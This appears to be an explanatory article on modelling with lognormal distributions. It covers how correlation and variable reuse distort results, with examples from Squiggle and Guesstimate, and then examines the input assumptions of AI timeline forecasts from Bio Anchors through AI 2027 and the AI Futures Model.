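All the results so far treat inputs as independent. If two inputs tend to be high together, their product is more spread out and their ratio is less so. For two inputs with the same σ, whose logarithms have correlation ρ, the variance of the logarithm is

product: 2σ²(1 + ρ)
ratio: 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The table applies these formulas to two "1 to 100" inputs, assuming that their logarithms are jointly normal. The product's median is always 100 and the ratio's is always 1.

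| ρ | 90% interval of product | Mean of product | 90% interval of ratio | Mean of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10 to 1,000 | 266 | 0.019 to 54 | 18.9 |
| 0 | 3.9 to 2,600 | 710 | 0.039 to 26 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 5,400 | 1,890 | 0.1 to 10 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | 5,040 | exactly 1 | 1 |

Correlation matters more as the number of inputs grows. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo simulations*, considers three inputs that each have an upper end 100 times the lower. The upper end of their product is 2,910 times its lower end if the inputs are independent, about 79,000 times if each pair has a correlation of 0.5, and a million times if they are perfectly correlated. In general, if n equally wide inputs have the same correlation ρ between each pair, the log variance of their product is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent.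 For ten inputs, a ρ of only 0.2 nearly triples the log variance.

A commenter on Hacker News criticised a Guesstimate model of startup funding for treating correlated inputs as independent. The model estimated how much venture capital had gone into companies that failed, using inputs such as the number of deals at each funding stage and the amount per deal, which all depend on how well venture capital is doing at the time. It gave a range of $22 billion to $39 billion. The commenter thought this was far too low, since losses in a crash like that of 2001 could easily be ten times larger, and considered a simulation essentially useless if it doesn't show how its results depend on correlation.

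Correlation probably can't explain a tenfold gap by itself. If the estimate were a product of six equally wide inputs, making them perfectly correlated instead of independent would increase the ratio of its upper bound to its lower bound from 1.8 to about 4. The individual ranges must also have been too narrow to include a crash.

Gooen replied that Guesstimate had no direct way to set correlations. This was probably the feature he most wanted to add, but it would have required another layer on top of a two-dimensional grid, and that had not been worth it. As a "somewhat hacky" substitute, he suggested making two cells depend on a third, which automatically correlates them. For multi-million-dollar decisions with hundreds of variables, he recommended more powerful tools.

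### Using the same variable twice

A program can also introduce errors by forgetting that two quantities are the same. The documentation for *squiggle.c* gives this example in Squiggle's notation:

a = 1 to 10
b = 2 * a
c = b / a

c should be 2. But if the program draws a new value of a for the last line, c becomes twice the ratio of two independent draws, with a median of 2, a mean of 3.3 and a 90% interval of 0.39 to 10. Sempere complained that users of Squiggle and squigglepy can't tell whether the program will reuse the value of a or draw a new one, because the samples are hidden from them. In *squiggle.c*, the user draws a number for a and does ordinary arithmetic with it.

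In *Does Squiggle treat multiple instances of the same variable as independent variables?*, a user reports that Squiggle calculated the variance of a standard normal variable as −0.023, when the correct value is 1. To calculate a variance, you multiply each deviation from the mean by itself and average the results. If Squiggle treats the two copies of the deviation as independent, the positive and negative products cancel out and the average is zero, apart from sampling error.

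The reply explained that Squiggle could keep track of a repeated variable only if it stored the variable as a list of samples. Here it had stored x as a formula and converted it to samples too late. The solution was to convert x once at the start, with SampleSet.fromDist(x), and use the result throughout, so that each sample of x is always paired with itself. Squiggle now uses samples by default, so the problem should mainly affect users who ask for exact formulas.

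Aligned samples are also why Gooen's substitute works in Guesstimate. They don't correlate two cells when a user types the same range into both to describe one quantity, because nothing in the model links the cells.

### Remedies

The most informative way to handle correlation is to model its cause. Suppose two inputs each have a range of about "1 to 100", and half the variance of each input's logarithm comes from the state of the market. A modeller can create a market cell of "0.2 to 5" and two separate cells of "2 to 50", then multiply each separate cell by the market cell. Both products have a 90% interval of about 1 to 97, and their logarithms have a correlation of 0.5. Readers can also then question specific assumptions, such as whether a bad market would cut both inputs to a fifth.

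If the cause of a correlation is unclear, squigglepy users can set the correlation directly. The Iman–Conover method then reorders the inputs' samples so that high values of one input tend to occur with high values of another, without changing either input's distribution. The modeller still has to choose the correlation, and it may be best to run the model at both 0 and 0.5 and report both results.

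Squiggle's truncate function can remove implausibly high values by discarding samples outside chosen limits. Cutting "1 to 10,000" off at 100,000 removes only 0.7% of the probability but lowers the mean from 5,040 to about 1,900. Cutting it off at 1 million gives a mean of about 3,500. Grilo also suggests replacing values above the limit with the limit itself, which gives a mean of about 2,500 for a limit of 100,000. Because the limit affects the mean this much, it needs a justification, such as the volume of a rock formation or the size of the world economy.

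Without such a reason, a modeller can report the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the mean. All three barely depend on the shape of the far tail, and 5,000 samples estimate them fairly well, although overconfidence and correlation still affect the 5th and 95th percentiles. A funder who wants to maximise expected benefit will still need the mean, and should also know how much of it comes from the top 5% of outcomes.

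## How do AI timeline models use lognormal inputs?

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress. The forecaster estimates how much compute that level of AI would require and projects how much developers will have each year. The forecast date is when the projection reaches the requirement. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so these forecasts usually count effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

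Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the requirement lies between 10²⁸ and 10³⁶ FLOP. Developers have 10²⁶ today, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. Then

years to arrival = (log₁₀ of the requirement − 26) / g

If g is 1, the median arrival time for AI of this level is 6 years, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 2 and 10 years. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the requirement, the arrival time follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 2.4 years.

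This removes the main problem with wide lognormals, which is that the mean can be far above almost all of the likely values. The mean requirement is about 6 × 10³⁸ FLOP, several hundred times the 95th percentile, and there is only a 0.3% chance that the true requirement exceeds that mean. But the forecast doesn't use it. The mean arrival time is 6 years, the same as the median, and a tenfold error in the requirement or the starting point moves the date by one year.

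Growth is a different matter, because the formula divides by it. The table keeps the same requirement and changes only the growth assumption.

| Growth in effective compute (orders of magnitude a year) | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| 1 for four years, then 0.5 | 2 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| Constant but unknown, lognormal with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 2 | 1.6 years | 5.7 years | 14 years |

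Uncertain growth barely changes the early dates but adds about four years to the 95th percentile. A slowdown has an even larger effect on the late dates.

### Earlier compute-based models

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI (AI with an enormous economic impact) with 2020 algorithms. The estimate is a weighted mixture of distributions from six hypotheses, each based on a biological quantity such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up.

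| Hypothesis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience one training example has to cover, and it ranges from a second to about 32 years. Cotra made the horizon log-uniform within each of the three neural-network hypotheses. For the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, she used a skewed lognormal multiplier with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. A single lognormal has no equivalent of the last row, where Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement exceeded the evolution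 estimate.

Cotra also linked two inputs, a model's operations per second and its number of parameters (adjustable numbers). A model that performs more operations per second usually has more parameters, so she gave the parameter count the same distribution as the operations per second, shifted down by 1.5 orders of magnitude. With training data growing as the 0.8 power of the parameter count, a tenfold larger model needs about 63 (10^1.8) times as much training compute. If the two inputs were independent, this part of the log variance would be about half as large.

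Cotra then adjusted for compute requirements that developers had already met. AlphaStar, a game-playing system, had used about 10²³ FLOP, and nobody had transformative AI. She set the probability below 10²³ to roughly zero, discounted values between 10²³ and 10²⁷ by less as they increased, and rescaled the remaining probability. This removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon hypothesis and less than 5% from the others.

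The same correction applies to any lognormal requirement as time passes, but it is often small. In the hypothetical forecast above, suppose developers reach 10²⁸ FLOP after two years without success. Deleting the 5% of the distribution below that level makes the median arrival date only about two months later.

Cotra's median date was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the AI boom but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible.

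Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model took its compute requirement from the same method and added a feedback loop, in which partly automated research speeds up further progress. Its *Monte Carlo analysis* page gives a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. The median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2043, the 20th percentile is 2032 and the 80th is 2071. With a lognormal requirement and constant growth, the 20th and 80th percentiles would be equally far from the median. In Davidson's model, the 80th is more than twice as far from the median as the 20th, so the bell-curve result above poorly describes models in which growth changes over time.

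Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* explicitly uses lognormal inputs. It multiplies past gains in computer-vision algorithms by a lognormal factor for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be. Epoch AI took the values for that factor from an internal poll. The maximum possible gain from better algorithms is also lognormal.

### The AI 2027 forecast

The forecast published with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, relied much more heavily on lognormals. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. They measured progress in time horizons instead of compute. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80%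 of the time. The evaluation group METR had found that these horizons were growing exponentially.

The first of their two methods extends this trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Most inputs are lognormals specified by 80% intervals, whereas Squiggle uses 90% intervals.

| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon needed, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
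| Horizon needed, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of internal over public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The doubling time came from weighing three trends. METR's tasks gave 7 months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months.

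Lifland's interval for the horizon needed spans a factor of 14,400, but the time to reach that horizon depends on its logarithm. His low, middle and high values are 9.4, 16.3 and 23.2 doublings from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025. At 4.5 months per doubling, reaching them takes between 3.5 and 8.7 years. The doubling time's interval, 2.5 to 9 months, spans a factor of only 3.6, but it changes the result more. If the horizon needed is fixed at the middle value of 10 years, reaching it takes between 3.4 and 12.2 years.

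Lifland and Jurkovic's second method starts when AI roughly matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the months needed to close several gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases. The method uses a lognormal distribution for the time needed to close each gap except one.

Some of these intervals are products of rough guesses. To estimate the gap for work without external feedback, Lifland guessed that removing feedback from the benchmark would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work gives even less feedback, and by 10% to 50% because earlier progress would have closed part of the gap. He asked the AI model o3-mini for the result and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months. If the three guesses are independent lognormals with 80% intervals, their product has an 80% interval of 0.7 to 27 months, so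 his upper end of 45 months is considerably higher than his guesses imply.

Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the gaps with a positive correlation because if one capability proves difficult, the others probably will too. Although the model adds the gaps instead of multiplying them, the correlation still makes both very early and very late dates more likely. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, their percentiles would add, so Lifland's estimates would give a median of 42.5 months and an 80% interval of about 6 to 295 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Independent gaps would give a higher median and a lower 90th percentile.

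### Does the growth curve matter more than the inputs?

Lifland and Jurkovic also assigned probabilities to three growth curves for the time horizon. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take as long as the last, 45% that each would take 10% less time, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were similar. The next table applies these curves to Lifland's horizon interval, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI-assisted research.

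| Each doubling takes | Horizon needed: 1 month | 10 years | 1,200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 3.4 years |
| The same time | 3.5 years | 6.1 years | 8.7 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 5.4 years | 14 years | 30 years |

On the accelerating curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, so the huge interval for the horizon needed changes the answer by only a year. The doubling times in months are 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches any horizon in less than 45 months.

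This was a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a blogger and computational physicist. titotal reports that when a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival was still 2035. The forecast also put no uncertainty on the starting horizon or on the 10% figure, although the 10% figure was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

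In the critique, titotal mostly did not address the lognormals, but said that this was not an endorsement. He did point out that the median of a sum of lognormals is higher than the sum of their medians, so running the model with every input at its median won't give the model's median output.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, replied that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary and that ideally they would have been uncertain about it too, but they found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also defended using judgement where there were no data. Without the built-in acceleration, they said, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but the chance would still be more than 10%.

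By then Lifland had revised the model, and the effects of his changes support titotal's emphasis on structure. Making the 10% figure uncertain moved the median by one month. More careful modelling of diminishing returns to research moved it by 13 months in the time-horizon method and 8 months in the other method. The authors later found a coding error in the speed-up from AI-assisted research that had shifted the median by about 9 months. We think a reader of this forecast should check the probabilities of the three curves before considering whether an input is lognormal.

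### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, returned to effective compute in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model's requirement is the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The forecasters set it by extrapolating METR's time horizons, because they consider benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain. They then run Monte Carlo simulations with different parameter values.

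The growth curve still has a large influence on the forecast. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that changing one parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His model uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons.

Lognormal inputs are evidently not necessary for forecasting AI timelines. Kwa draws his inputs from triangular distributions, which rise in a straight line from a hard minimum to a peak and fall to a hard maximum. For example, he assumes that effective compute must grow by a factor of between e^1.5 and e^4.2 (about 4.5 and 67) to raise the automated share of AI research from 50% to 73%. He draws the inputs independently, but calculates two of the model's exponents from the same pair of draws, so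 those exponents are correlated. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and Kwa concludes that the AI Futures Model's findings are fairly robust to simplification.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two more ways to set the compute requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each forecaster now weights the three methods and combines the results into a mixture, as Cotra did with her hypotheses.

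The forecasters give uplift the most weight, partly because they are less uncertain about what level of uplift an Automated Coder implies. In a simple version of the model, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the target uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. But if today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take 44 months. A lognormal is better applied to uplift minus 1 than to uplift itself, because an uplift close to 1 means a very long wait.

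### Comparing the inputs with later measurements

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the doubling time of time horizons at about 3.6 months. That is inside Lifland and Jurkovic's interval of 2.5 to 9 months, at about the 29th percentile of their lognormal.

Older estimates of algorithmic progress did worse. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares Epoch AI's range for baseline growth, 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, with forecasting tournament ranges of 0.09 to 0.2 from superforecasters and 0.15 to 0.23 from experts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated a sixfold gain a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude, which is above all three ranges. Epoch AI's range can't be judged directly against that estimate, because its baseline described computer vision and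 the model multiplies it by the separate lognormal factor.

Training compute is harder to compare. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A forecaster who relied on the public estimates could therefore have overestimated training compute and underestimated algorithmic progress. These errors partly cancel in effective compute, but they matter if compute and algorithmic efficiency later grow at different rates.

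None of this tests the lognormal shape, because a normal distribution with the same 10th and 90th percentiles as the doubling-time input would also have contained the 3.6 months. The two differ mainly in the tails. The chance of a doubling time above 12 months is 3.2% under the lognormal and 0.7% under the normal. A hundred independent forecasts like this one would produce, on average, about three such outcomes under the lognormal and one under the normal, so even a hundred might not be enough to tell which shape fits better. The inputs to AI timelines are also far from independent, since a single surge in AI progress can push several of them in the same direction.
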